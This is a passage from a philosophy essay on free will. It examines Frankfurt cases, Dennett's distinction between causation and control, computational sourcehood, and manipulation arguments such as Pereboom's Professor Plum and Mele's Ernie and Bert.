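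Frankfurt's defenders answered that any freedom Jones has left is too slight to matter. If all he could have done differently was show a sign that he was about to decide to resign, before Black took over, it is hard to see why his responsibility for lying should depend on that. They also devised more complicated cases to remove even these "flickers of freedom". The dispute has continued for more than fifty years.

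The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a simpler objection. Black has the power to take away Jones's ability to decide otherwise, but he never uses that power. Concluding that Jones lacks the ability confuses having a power with exercising it. On this view, Jones is constantly at risk of losing his ability to do otherwise, but he hasn't lost it.

Unlike most incompatibilists, van Inwagen thinks Frankfurt was probably right about the principle he attacked. But van Inwagen still believes that responsibility requires free will. In his view, a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if at some time, possibly much earlier, he could have prevented it. A drunk driver whose reflexes are too slow to avoid a pedestrian can be responsible for the death, because he could earlier have avoided driving drunk. A sober driver who also had no time to swerve is not responsible. Van Inwagen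 maintains that no case like Frankfurt's can refute this second principle, though others disagree.

Whether or not Frankfurt's case works, it convinced many compatibilists that they could defend responsibility without answering the consequence argument. If Jones is responsible even though Black left him no alternative, then his responsibility depends on how he actually came to lie, not on what else he could have done. Incompatibilists who accept the case need a different reason to think that determinism rules out responsibility. They usually say that a determined person is not the source of what he does, which leads back to the origination argument.

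The shift also affected how philosophers use the word "compatibilism". In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 59.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism and 13.7 per cent libertarianism. Van Inwagen suspects that many of the compatibilists meant only that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility. Someone with that view could agree with him that Maya had no alternative to returning the wallet and still think she deserves credit for it.

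### One undetermined atom

Suppose the consequence argument is sound, so that no one has a choice about anything if determinism is true. Its conclusion still doesn't apply to a world where everything is determined except the timing of one atom's decay, in a galaxy too far away for the decay to affect Maya in her lifetime. Like the particles that appear once every thousand years in the earlier example, the atom makes determinism false without helping Maya have a choice.

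An incompatibilist can adjust the argument to deal with this. The derivation needs only the claim that H and L entail M, not the whole of determinism, and that claim is still true in the world with the atom. So the argument, if sound, supports the more specific requirement that Maya has a choice about returning the wallet only if H and L leave it open whether she returns it.

But H and L could leave this open without giving her a choice. Suppose the only undetermined event was whether a phone would ring as she picked up the wallet. If it had rung, she would have panicked and run off with the money. It didn't ring, and everything else followed inevitably. H and L together with the phone's silence entail M, although H and L alone do not. No one had a choice about the phone either, so by Beta 2 no one had a choice about M.

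To escape this version of the argument, Maya needs an undetermined event in the history of her action that was up to her. That event might be her decision about the wallet or her decision at sixteen to own up about the broken window. The argument leaves open what would make an undetermined event up to her and when it would have to occur. Balaguer, in *Determinism and Its Relevance to the Free-Will Question*, therefore separates the question of whether every event is determined from the question of whether people's decisions are undetermined at the moment they feel torn and choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, incompatibilists disagree about where the undetermined step must occur in the process leading to an action. Even if the consequence argument is sound, it does not settle that disagreement, because it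 does not show that the step must be in the decision itself.

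## Is being caused by the past the same as being controlled by it?

In his review of the book *Just Deserts*, Stuart Jeffries recalls Albert Einstein telling a reporter in 1929 that he claimed credit for nothing, because everything is determined "by forces over which we have no control". We have no control over the distant past or the laws of nature, but it doesn't follow that they control us. Maya and the moon, for example, have no control over each other.

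Compatibilists use this difference to answer the origination argument. They say Maya's decision to return the wallet can be her own even if the past fully caused it, because the past did not control her. If this is right, we can distinguish her from outside forces without an undetermined step.

### What a controller has to do

Daniel Dennett defends this reply in *Just Deserts* (2021), a debate with Gregg Caruso, who thinks nobody has free will whether or not determinism is true. Dennett argues that your past would have to monitor feedback about your behaviour and adjust its interventions in order to control you, and that this is nonsense. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by measuring it, comparing it with a target and switching the heating on or off. A log fire also affects the temperature but doesn't control it, because it keeps burning however hot the room gets.

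In a lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) illustrated the difference between causation and control by contrasting remote control with ballistic trajectories. A drone's pilot can see it drifting and bring it back on course. Someone who throws a stone causes it to land where it does, but can't steer it after letting go. The world of 100 million years ago can influence Maya at most in the way the thrower influences the stone.

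Control may not require feedback, though. A gunner who has measured the wind and aimed carefully seems to control where the shell lands, even though she can't correct it in flight. But she has a target and chose her aim to hit it. Nothing in the dust and gas of the early solar system was aiming at a returned wallet, so the distant past doesn't control Maya even by this weaker standard. Another person who planned Maya's life might meet it.

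Dennett thinks that people with a roughly normal past control themselves. They notice what they are doing, respond to reasons and change their goals. We try to reason with adults but not with bears or babies, because adults can usually respond appropriately. Caruso accepts that this difference is real and important, but objects that the reasons that move us, and the likes and dislikes that make us who we are, "are ultimately the result of factors beyond our control". Dennett replies, "So what?" He thinks people grow into autonomy. A child has no control over this process at first, but as she matures she controls more and more of her choices, thoughts and attitudes.

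Dennett's reply works well against anyone who thinks the past controls us like a puppeteer, but Caruso's objection doesn't depend on that idea. He can accept that Maya controls herself very well and still say she doesn't deserve credit, because she isn't responsible for being the person who exercises that control. His objection doesn't support the demand for an undetermined step either, since he thinks it applies equally if chance helped to make her who she is.

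The two also mean different things by "deserve". Suppose you break a promise that Dennett was relying on, and you have no excuse. He blames you and thinks you deserve it, because people have to be able to count on each other. He compares this to a footballer deserving a penalty for a foul. Derk Pereboom points out in the book's foreword that desert of this kind isn't basic, because it depends on what makes the game work well. He adds that few people think the kind of free will Dennett defends is incompatible with determinism. So the distinction between causation and control removes one reason to think determinism is a threat, but it leaves open whether basic desert requires more than self-control.

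### Many causes and one present state

Even if nothing in the past controlled Maya, one might still think that her parents, not Maya, were the real source of what she did. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) considers a similar worry in *The Ultimate Source*. Suppose you stand in front of a burning orphanage, agonize about what to do, and finally run in and carry out a toddler. You would have stayed outside if your parents hadn't once told you that people should help one another. The worry is that your parents, not you, made the decision.

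Yudkowsky's main answer is that many earlier events each make a difference to what happens, and none of them is the single true cause. Any asteroid big enough to reach the ground could have prevented the assassination of President Kennedy by landing on Lee Harvey Oswald at the right moment. So "my decision caused me to run in", "my upbringing caused me to run in" and "natural selection built me so that I ran in" can all be true. Yudkowsky also imagines someone crediting the superhero comics you read as a child. The comics' writers may have helped make you a person who would run in, but they never pictured this fire or agonized about it.

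This answers Darrow's attempt to move the blame for the Franks murder back from one person to the next, as if finding an earlier cause removed the later one. It doesn't refute the more careful origination argument, which allows that Maya's thoughts were among the causes.

Yudkowsky offers two other answers. One is that if your parents had raised you differently, a different person would have been standing in front of the orphanage. This is doubtful if taken literally. Maya can sensibly say that *she* would have been less honest with different parents. The better answer is that if your parents had raised you differently and yet exactly the same brain had somehow ended up in front of the fire, you would have done the same thing. Your present state "screens off" your upbringing. In terms of probability, this means that

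P(choice given present state and upbringing) = P(choice given present state).

Suppose 200 people each find a wallet in a world where determinism is true. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities are just proportions of these people. Half of them had parents like Maya's, and 90 of those 100 are in a state of mind in which they care more about the owner than the money. Only 40 of the other 100 are. Everyone in the caring state returns the wallet, and everyone else keeps it.

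People with parents like Maya's return the wallet with probability 0.9, and people with other parents do so with probability 0.4, so upbringing matters a great deal. But people in the caring state return it with probability 1 whichever parents they had. Once you know that someone is in that state, learning about their childhood doesn't help you predict what they will do. Upbringing makes its difference by affecting how many people are in the caring state.

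The equation can also hold without determinism. Suppose that people in the caring state have a 0.9 chance of returning the wallet, with nothing else determining whether they do. We would then expect 81 of the 90 with parents like Maya's to return it, and 36 of the 40 with other parents, which is 0.9 in both groups. The present state has to be described in enough detail, though, including whether Maya's mother is standing next to her.

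An incompatibilist can turn this argument around. Let H again be the complete state of the world at a remote time, and keep the laws fixed. If determinism is true, the probability of Maya's choice given H is already 1, so adding her present state changes nothing:

P(choice given H and present state) = P(choice given H).

On these probabilities alone, the distant past screens off Maya just as well as Maya screens off the distant past. Yudkowsky's answer also depends on the order of causes. The past affects the future only through the present, and he says nobody can compute the future without computing the present as an intermediate step. H leads to a returned wallet only by leading to Maya standing there and thinking about the owner.

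This is an important fact about Maya, but it is also true of dominoes. The first domino can knock over the last only through those in between, and given how any one domino falls, the earlier ones make no further difference to what follows. So a person's present state must have some further feature if it is to make her decision her own.

### Writing one's own past

Influences can be decisive together even when none is decisive alone, just as your neurons together control your choice although no single neuron does. Yudkowsky suggests that people feel there must be something more because they look at the influences on a hard decision one at a time and notice that none is decisive. For example, your concern for the children didn't force you into the orphanage, since you would have gone next door instead if that had been necessary to prevent a nuclear war. People then conclude that something else,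 their real will, must have settled the matter.

Yudkowsky then asks what it would take to be the sole ultimate source of one's actions. As an author, he can make his character Brennan step off a cliff, become kinder or have had a different childhood. But even if you had this much power over yourself, your present aims would guide how you used it, and those aims came from somewhere. To be the sole ultimate source, you would need what he calls "Author\*" control, which means having written your whole life, including your past, without that life having influenced you first. He half-remembered the idea from a paper he couldn't find.

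Even a time machine wouldn't give a person full control over what made her who she is. Suppose that Jane travels back in time, builds herself out of atoms and supervises her own childhood up to the day she leaves. She has power over her entire past, but that past also shaped the woman using that power. Jane also didn't decide that this loop would exist rather than one with a different Jane in it.

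Author\* control is plainly impossible. Someone would need it to owe *nothing* to outside influences, but most incompatibilists don't require that. Kane, for example, requires only that Maya had some part in forming her own character.

### Freedom from control, or an open future?

Two people can agree that being caused by the past is different from being controlled by it, and still disagree about whether that is enough for free will. One wants to be free from external control and doesn't mind determinism as such, while the other wants an open future, in which she can bring about things that were not already inevitable. The second person might say that if the past had already fixed whether Maya would pass an exam, her studying was pointless.

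Put that way, the complaint repeats the fatalist's mistake, since Maya may well pass because she studied. A more reasonable complaint is that only one result was ever possible, even though her efforts make a difference.

Someone worried about control can answer that an undetermined world sounds harder to steer, because steering requires your actions to have the effects you expect. A contributor to the online discussion *what is it like to be a compatibilist* gives a related reason for wanting a tight connection between past and future. If someone you might do business with has stolen money before, you want your beliefs about how to treat people to determine whether you deal with him. The contributor claims to control the future precisely because a brain with those beliefs connects the past theft to the refusal to do business.

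Someone who wants an open future can accept this and put the undetermined step before the decision. For example, it might be undetermined which options occur to Maya. Once she has chosen one, her body carries out her decision as reliably as ever.

This is a good reply to the worry about steering. But why should Maya prefer undetermined options to determined ones, if the process that produces them is outside her control in both cases? Undetermined options leave her no freer from outside control, so the reason to prefer them must be that openness is valuable in itself or that it makes some further kind of control possible.

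### What makes a choice one's own

Compatibilists have described in more detail what Maya has and a domino lacks. Harry Frankfurt, who devised the case of Jones and Black, looked for the difference in what people want to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) explains that he distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act.

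Some second-order desires have nothing to do with action. A psychotherapist might want to feel a craving for narcotics in order to understand a patient, without wanting the craving to make her take any. But if someone wants a particular desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. On his account, a person acts of her own free will if and only if her action comes from the will she wants to have.

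Two addicts crave a drug they can't resist, and both also have some desire not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on her desire to abstain, so when her craving makes her take the drug, she does not act of her own free will. The willing addict is happy to act on her craving, so she does act of her own free will, even though she couldn't have resisted it either. When Maya finds the wallet, she wants to keep the money, but she also wants to return the wallet to its owner. If she wants to act on the second desire, and does, then returning the wallet is her own act, whether or not the past determined both that desire and her wish to act on it.

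This account has two serious problems. First, as Gary Watson pointed out in 1975, a person can feel at odds with her second-order desires too. If a first-order desire doesn't speak for Maya merely because she has it, it isn't clear why a second-order desire should, and appealing to a third level only raises the question again. Second, the account ignores how the desires came to fit together. If the drug or a hypnotist had damaged the willing addict's judgement and made her willing, her desires would fit together just as well.

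John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a different condition, that the process leading to an action must respond to reasons. Maya's ordinary deliberation meets this condition. If she had noticed the wallet was her own, she would have kept it, and if the owner had been standing in the street, she would have called out instead of going to the police. But a compulsive thief might take a wallet however strong the reasons against it.

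Fischer and Ravizza focus on the process that leads to an action, which they call a "mechanism", because the *person* may be unable to respond to reasons even when the process can. In the encyclopedia's example, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo. Jimi Hendrix could normally persuade him to switch to guitar, but a demon, Jerry Garcia, is ready to make him keep playing the banjo if he hesitates. Zappa therefore can't stop, whatever anyone says. But Garcia never intervenes, and the deliberation that actually led Zappa to play would have led him to stop if Hendrix had asked and Garcia had been absent. Fischer calls this "guidance control". A completely determined process can have it, because it depends on what the process would do if the reasons were different.

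They also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which depends on its history. In their 1998 book, *Responsibility and Control*, they say that people make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them. A child learns that her choices have effects and comes to see herself as the source of those effects. She also comes to accept that other people can fairly be angry or grateful for what she does. Finally, these beliefs have to be appropriately based on her evidence. Parents usually start this process by treating a child as responsible before she quite is. None of this process seems to need an undetermined step.

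The condition about evidence is partly meant to exclude someone who gets these beliefs from electrodes in her brain. But it relies heavily on the word "appropriate". A child in a deterministic world who learns from her parents and a patient whose beliefs come from electrodes both have beliefs with causes outside them. Most people would say that only the child formed hers in the right way, and it would be good to have an account of why.

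### Can a computer predict the cook without copying him?

Yudkowsky said that nobody could compute the future without computing the present on the way. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, the physicists Krumm and Müller (2021) tried to turn a similar idea into a precise claim about prediction. They imagine John Smith, an emotional cook who knows thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned his apartment and his brain, and a computer in a locked safe has used the scan to work out what he would cook.

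Earlier writers had concentrated on how long such a prediction would take. Stephen Wolfram suggested that human behaviour may be "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to predict it is to simulate every detail. Seth Lloyd argued that any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. These results might explain why people *seem* free. But Krumm and Müller point out that John's freedom can't depend on whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast. It depends instead on whether the computation in the safe contained anything that corresponds to his thoughts about his wife.

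If a computer could correctly predict John's choice by some method unrelated to his thoughts, John might well worry that his thoughts were irrelevant. But if every successful prediction has to go through a copy of those thoughts, then John, or another representation of him, produces the answer each time. Krumm and Müller call this *computational sourcehood*. A process has it if reproducing the process's behaviour typically requires an almost exact step-by-step simulation of everything relevant in it, however long the simulation takes. They conjecture that most processes have this property.

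Their formal version uses Turing machines, which are simple idealized computers. Let T be a machine that represents John, and let U be a universal machine, which can reproduce the output of any other machine when given a description of it. If U really simulates T, it should be possible to read off each stage of T's work from some stage of U's:

state of T at step t = φ(state of U at step τ(t)).

τ(t) is the step at which U has finished simulating step t of T, and φ is a rule for reading T's state from U's. Textbook universal machines satisfy this with a very simple φ. The conjecture is that something similar holds for every universal machine and a wide range of machines T. It can't hold for every T, because U might detect a wasteful machine, such as one that computes a huge prime number and then outputs nothing, and skip the computation.

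The difficulty is deciding which rules φ to allow, because the claim becomes trivial if φ can be too powerful. For example, suppose a clock does nothing but count its own steps. A rule could read the count, run John's program for that many steps and report the result. The clock would then qualify as simulating John, even though the rule did all the computation. Krumm and Müller show that this trick works even if φ has to run quickly, in time proportional to the amount of data it reads.

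But if φ has to be simple, the claim seems to be false. A universal machine could simulate John faithfully but keep nearly all of its records encrypted, decrypting only the one or two items it needs at each step. No simple rule could recover John's state from these records. Krumm and Müller only sketch this argument, but it led them to drop the simplicity requirement. They suggest instead that φ should preserve structure, so that similar states of John correspond to similar states of the computer. The clock fails this test, but they have no rigorous definition of "similar". They left the conjecture unsettled, and the published version is titled *Free Agency and Determinism: Is There a Sensible Definition of Computational Sourcehood?* (2023).

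The encrypted machine doesn't seem to be a real threat to John, because his thoughts still occur in it in some form. The example mainly shows how hard it is to define "containing a copy". A bigger limitation is that the conjecture is meant to cover most processes, including many that aren't agents. A storm might have computational sourcehood, but nobody thinks it has free will. A later paper, *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), adds further requirements, including that the agent adapts to contexts relevant to its goals and directs energy towards keeping itself going. These bring the definition closer to living agents, but they don't distinguish an agent who formed her own goals from one whose goals were implanted.

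### Is it Maya or her neurons?

In *Only what exists can cause*, the neuroscientists Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) draw the boundary of a person very differently, using integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness. On this theory, to exist physically is to have the power to affect things and be affected by them. A conscious being is a set of parts that, as a whole, has more of this power over itself than any overlapping set does. They measure how unified a set is by dividing it where the division makes the least difference and calculating how much of its causal power over itself is lost. Neurons outside the set that makes up the conscious being are only background conditions, however much they influence it.

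On this view, there is a fact about where Maya ends and the outside world begins, and her consciousness marks the boundary. Tononi and colleagues argue that when she imagines alternatives, considers reasons, decides and acts, she causes the action, rather than her individual neurons or atoms. They also say that such decisions can change who a person becomes, and that this increases the person's responsibility.

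This addresses a different threat from the origination argument. Someone who says "your neurons did it, not you" worries that a person's parts leave nothing for the whole to do at the same moment, while "your ancestors did it" is a worry about earlier causes. Even if Maya as a whole causes her choice, one can still ask what made her the way she is.

The physicists and the neuroscientists also disagree about what a person is. Krumm and Müller identify John with the pattern of his thoughts, so a detailed enough simulation contains him. Tononi and colleagues think a computer simulating a brain would not be conscious and would not cause anything in the relevant sense. At most one side has drawn the boundary of a person correctly, and neither boundary depends on whether an undetermined step lies behind the choice.

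### The same state without the same past

Suppose that Maya used to keep any money she found. One night a neuroscientist secretly rewires her brain, and by morning it is exactly as it would have been after an honest upbringing, down to false memories of her parents' advice. She finds the wallet, thinks about the owner and returns it. Her present state screens off the rewiring as completely as it would have screened off an upbringing:

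P(choice given present state and rewiring) = P(choice given present state).

She wants to be moved by her concern for the owner, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Her deliberation responds to reasons. A computer would have to go through the same thoughts to predict her, and her brain is as integrated as anyone's. The neuroscientist could monitor and adjust her during the operation, but he may be unable to do either by the time she picks up the wallet. In that case, he no longer controls her by Dennett's definition.

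Actual brainwashing usually isn't like this, because it tends to leave people with convictions they can't question, so they fail the test of responding to reasons. But if the rewired Maya is an exact duplicate of the honest one, no test of her present state alone can tell them apart. A compatibilist has to either accept that the rewired Maya acts as freely as the honest one, as Frankfurt seems committed to doing, or say that a person's history matters to whether she acts freely.

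Screening off doesn't rule out the second option. Screening off means that the past has no further effect on what Maya does once her present state is given, but whether something belongs to a person can depend on facts that have no further effects. If Maya buys one bicycle and steals an identical one, they ride the same way, but only the first is hers. Similarly, how she got her concern for other people could affect whether it is hers without affecting how it moves her.

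A promising requirement for a person's history is that changes to her values come mostly through her own ability to consider them, rather than bypassing it. Maya's parents told her why honesty mattered, she could argue with them, and she had years to test what they said against her own experience. The old Maya never had a chance to object to the rewiring. This requirement is more promising than one that only rules out interference by other agents, because if lightning had rewired Maya's brain in the same way, her new honesty would seem just as foreign to her, even though nobody had controlled her.

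This can only be a matter of degree, since an infant has no values with which to judge what her parents teach her. Dennett accepts that children start out this way, and Fischer and Ravizza's account of taking responsibility describes how a child might come to have a mechanism of her own. But a compatibilist who relies on this needs to explain why influences that a baby can't assess don't undermine her free will later, while the same influences in adulthood would. A plausible explanation is that a baby has no settled outlook to override, and that she will have time to revise the one she is given.

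If the neuroscientist had left an undetermined 0.1 chance that the rewired Maya would keep the wallet, returning it would be no more her own act than before, because she would still have had no part in how she came to care about the owner. An incompatibilist can agree and say that if determinism is true, no one has such a part, because even a child's arguments with her parents were settled before her birth. Compatibilists answer that the child still had those arguments and they still changed her. This answer is hardest to defend when another agent has planned her whole childhood, including the arguments. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have proposed a causal test to distinguish that case from an ordinary determined one.

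## Would a person whose whole life was designed in advance be free?

The neuroscientist who secretly rewired Maya's brain replaced values she already had. A compatibilist can say her new honesty isn't her own, because she never had a chance to consider the change. But suppose someone had planned her whole life before it began, including her parents' lessons and her arguments with them. She would have had no earlier values to replace, and she would have thought about everything her parents taught her. If she still seems unfree, a compatibilist has to explain how she differs from anyone else in a deterministic world.

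Manipulation arguments use cases like this against compatibilism. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the usual form:

1. A certain manipulated person in a deterministic world is neither free nor responsible for what she does.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility distinguishes her from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
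3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible for what they do.

Philosophers who use the argument try to describe a victim who meets every condition compatibilists set for free will. Premise 1 then depends on readers' reactions to the story, usually their judgment about whether the victim is responsible.

### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom's version has four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and in each he passes the leading compatibilist tests. He acts in character, passes Frankfurt's test and responds to reasons. He also understands moral reasons, and usually acts on them when his selfish reasons are weak. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, quotes the cases from Pereboom's 2001 book. In outline, they are:

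- Case 1: Neuroscientists made Plum and can control him with something like radio. Just before he thinks about what to do, they press buttons that make his reasoning selfish, and they produce his mental states from moment to moment.
- Case 2: Neuroscientists made Plum but can't control him directly. They programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, and in his present circumstances this guarantees that he will kill White.
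- Case 3: Plum is an ordinary human being, but his family and community trained him strictly to reason in the same way. He was too young to prevent or change the training, and it determines what he does now.
- Case 4: Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. He is exactly as selfish as in the other cases, and his reasons and circumstances guarantee that he will kill White.

Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. For example, if programming excuses him, so should a strict upbringing, which is much like programming spread over several years. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, where Plum is like anyone else in a deterministic world.

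Pereboom's explanation for these verdicts is that Plum's action always results from "a deterministic causal process that traces back to factors beyond his control". This is close to the origination argument, whose first premise badly needed support. If Pereboom is right, judgements about particular cases supply it. Matheson thinks Pereboom's argument doesn't need this explanation, because if none of the differences between the cases matters, the verdict on Case 4 already follows.

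A compatibilist who thinks that Plum is responsible in Case 4 but not in Case 1 ought to be able to say which step between them matters, because Pereboom takes only three steps and they are fairly large. Arguments that proceed by small steps can mislead, since a row of paint samples can run from red to orange without any two neighbours looking different.

### Ernie and Bert

In Alfred Mele's thought experiment, a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact state. From these she works out that if she assembles certain atoms into a zygote, or fertilized egg, in a woman named Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about. Ernie will have excellent self-control. He will think rationally, judge that a certain act is best, and do it for that reason. Diana makes the zygote and does not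 intervene again.

Bert's life matches Ernie's in every detail, including his thoughts as he decides to do the same thing. The only difference is that Bert's parents conceived him in the ordinary way and nobody planned what he would do. If Ernie isn't responsible for his act, it is hard to see how Bert could be responsible for his.

Ernie is a harder case for compatibilists than the rewired Maya, because Diana finished her work before he had any values or any ability to consider them. He also learned as a child to see himself as the source of what he does, as Bert did, so Fischer and Ravizza's account of ownership doesn't exclude him. But it is probably less obvious that Ernie isn't responsible than that Plum isn't in Case 1, where scientists interfere with Plum's brain as he decides.

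### Does it matter that someone planned it?

Compatibilists can reply in two ways, which Michael McKenna called the soft line and the hard line. On the soft line, they accept that the victim isn't responsible but find a relevant difference between him and an ordinary person. On the hard line, they hold that the victim is responsible if the ordinary person is. Some philosophers take different lines on different cases. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, because the process that produces his decision isn't his own, but is responsible in Case 2, where the designers acted only at the start.

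Andrei Buckareff (2025) takes the soft line on Case 1 in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that this Plum doesn't really decide anything. Something counts as a person's intentional action only if her intentions or desires cause it in the right way. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused this, but he didn't let go intentionally.

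Another agent can also interfere with a person's control. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who detects someone's intentions and chooses to produce the nerve signals that will carry them out. The movements match the person's intentions, but the neurophysiologist decides whether they happen. Buckareff thinks Case 1 is similar. Plum starts the process by intending to make up his mind about White, but the neuroscientists guide it to make sure he decides their way. An implant that carried signals around damaged brain tissue would be different, because it would help Plum make up his own mind. Ordinary determinism would also be different, because no one else would be guiding him. Buckareff adds that the result would be the same if the neuroscientists only made the decision more likely, so it doesn't matter whether the process is deterministic.

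This works best against the 2001 version, in which the scientists produce Plum's states from moment to moment. Kristin Demetriou had already objected that Plum isn't an agent in that version, because his thoughts no longer cause one another. Matheson replied that the scientists could let Plum's thoughts cause most of what follows and add only what was needed to keep him on course, like a friend who badgers us into doing what we have already agreed to do. Pereboom instead changed the case so that the scientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, and his own selfish reasoning leads to the decision. Pereboom points out that people may reason more selfishly after hearing that their team has lost, and nobody thinks they have stopped being agents.

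Buckareff answers that nobody uses the news of a defeat to guarantee a particular decision. This is a real difference, but it doesn't seem to stop Plum from guiding his own thoughts after the scientists press the button. Buckareff also acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover Case 2 or Ernie, and that Pereboom could start his series with Case 2.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have a soft-line reply that does cover Ernie. Their example resembles Maya's: a designed man and his undesigned double each find a wallet containing $500, think about returning it, and keep the money. They call the men Manny and Danny, but Ernie and Bert will do. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, explain the test, which builds on the idea that one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. Both Diana's decision and Ernie's are causes of the theft in this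 sense. The *source* is the cause with the strongest link to the effect, and two things make a link stronger:

- reliability: with the circumstances held fixed, the link predicts the effect under a wider range of changes to the cause;
- stability: the link continues to predict the effect across a wider range of changes in the circumstances.

Once Bert has decided to keep the money, he will do so whatever the weather or the color of the wallet, though not if a police officer suddenly appears. No event in the distant past has such a strong link to the theft, so Bert's decision is its source. Ernie's decision is linked to his theft in the same way, but Diana's decision has a stronger link. If a police officer were going to appear, Diana would have foreseen it and planned differently. So Diana, not Ernie, is the source of his theft.

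This is a more precise version of Dennett's idea that a controller adjusts to circumstances. If it works, it also answers the origination argument by explaining how a determined person can be the source of an action whose causes go back before his birth.

Tierney and Glick object that reliability and stability can conflict. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on Thursday evening. The assassin's decision is more reliably linked to the murder, because he could have chosen many methods and times, and each choice would have led to a different killing. The boss mainly chose whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is more stably linked to the murder, because the job gives the assassin a reason to persist if circumstances change. If stability matters more, the assassin isn't the source of a murder that he planned and carried out. If reliability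 matters more, Diana may no longer count as the source of Ernie's theft. Tierney and Glick conclude that any way of settling the conflict either gives the wrong verdict about responsibility or undermines the reply to the manipulation argument.

The test also makes Ernie's responsibility depend on what Diana had in mind. Suppose she had assembled the same zygote because she liked the pattern, with no idea what he would do. Deery and Nahmias accept that Ernie could then be the source of the theft, although everything about him and his life would be the same. Responsibility could depend on facts outside a person, as ownership of a bicycle does, but it is hard to see why Ernie should deserve blame only if Diana, whom he never met, had not planned what he would do.

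In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias question whether Diana is possible. They argue that determinism doesn't make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws like ours. This would rule out Diana as Mele describes her. But De Marco and Cyr point out that the manipulation argument can do without perfect prediction if a victim still seems not to be responsible when a manipulator has only a very good chance of getting her way.

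### Taking away the manipulator

If victims of manipulation seem unfree only because someone is using them, they should no longer seem unfree when nobody is using them. Pereboom imagines a machine that formed spontaneously, without a designer, and does to Plum what the neuroscientists did. He thinks Plum still isn't responsible. A compatibilist could say that a person is responsible only if no agent or machine manipulates them, but Pereboom says the only reason to add this condition would be to get the desired result. Matheson thinks the four-case argument depends on this fifth case.

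De Marco and Cyr describe a case with no machine, similar to the one in which lightning might have rewired Maya. An electromagnetic storm gives Natalie, a very kind woman, a killer's values as she sleeps, and she kills her neighbour. Many people will judge that she isn't responsible. But a compatibilist can give the same explanation as for Maya, and people in a deterministic world don't normally change this suddenly.

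In Xiaofei Liu's machine case, which is closer to ordinary life, Plum grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed. The signals shape his character and sometimes prompt particular thoughts, but he ends up thinking like an ordinary person. Liu argues that Plum is like anyone else in a deterministic world in the relevant ways, and so is responsible for killing White. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, replies that Plum's responsibility depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly transform a man whose values would have kept him from even wanting to kill White, he may well not be responsible.

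A weaker influence may make no difference to responsibility. In one of Mele's examples, Carl has promised himself to go six months without snacks. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. It is implausible that his responsibility for eating those snacks depends on whether the manipulator caused the urges or they arose normally.

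So the machine cases don't take us all the way from Case 1 to ordinary determinism. Someone whose values the machine suddenly replaces differs in a relevant way from an ordinary person, but it is much less clear that he isn't responsible if the machine influences him gradually throughout his life. Replacing Diana doesn't help the incompatibilist either. If blind natural causes had assembled Ernie's zygote, he would be another Bert, and the two sides disagree about whether Bert is responsible.

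Kearns turned this difficulty into a dilemma in 2012. If manipulation takes away the victim's responsibility, he differs in a relevant way from an ordinary determined person. If it doesn't, incompatibilists should be able to describe, without mentioning manipulation, a determined person who seems not to be responsible. Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, answers that manipulation may help us *notice* that someone is unfree without being what makes him unfree. Matheson finds this implausible. If manipulation was your only reason for thinking that Ernie isn't responsible, learning that it is irrelevant leaves you with no reason to think so.

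Todd's answer can work if the story draws attention to something else that matters, such as the fact that causes outside Ernie settled his life before he was born. But the same is true of Bert, and compatibilists will ask why it matters for either of them.

### Accepting that the victim is responsible

Harry Frankfurt took the hard line, holding that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is responsible for the choices it leads to, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. McKenna supports the hard line by going through Pereboom's cases in reverse. He argues that an open-minded person should start out undecided about whether Plum is responsible in Case 4. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should be undecided about Case 1 too. McKenna thinks leaving the question undecided is enough for compatibilists, because incompatibilists are the ones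 offering an argument. He also notes that we hold people responsible for what they do after radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled, such as those some new parents and religious converts report.

Sofia Jeppsson adds that we should look at the choice from Plum's point of view. Her example is the Hologram Doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager*, who follows a program but seems responsible to viewers because they consider his decisions and reasons from his point of view. Even if Plum knew that scientists had manipulated him, he would still have to weigh the reasons for and against killing White. Jeppsson thinks we should judge other people from this perspective too.

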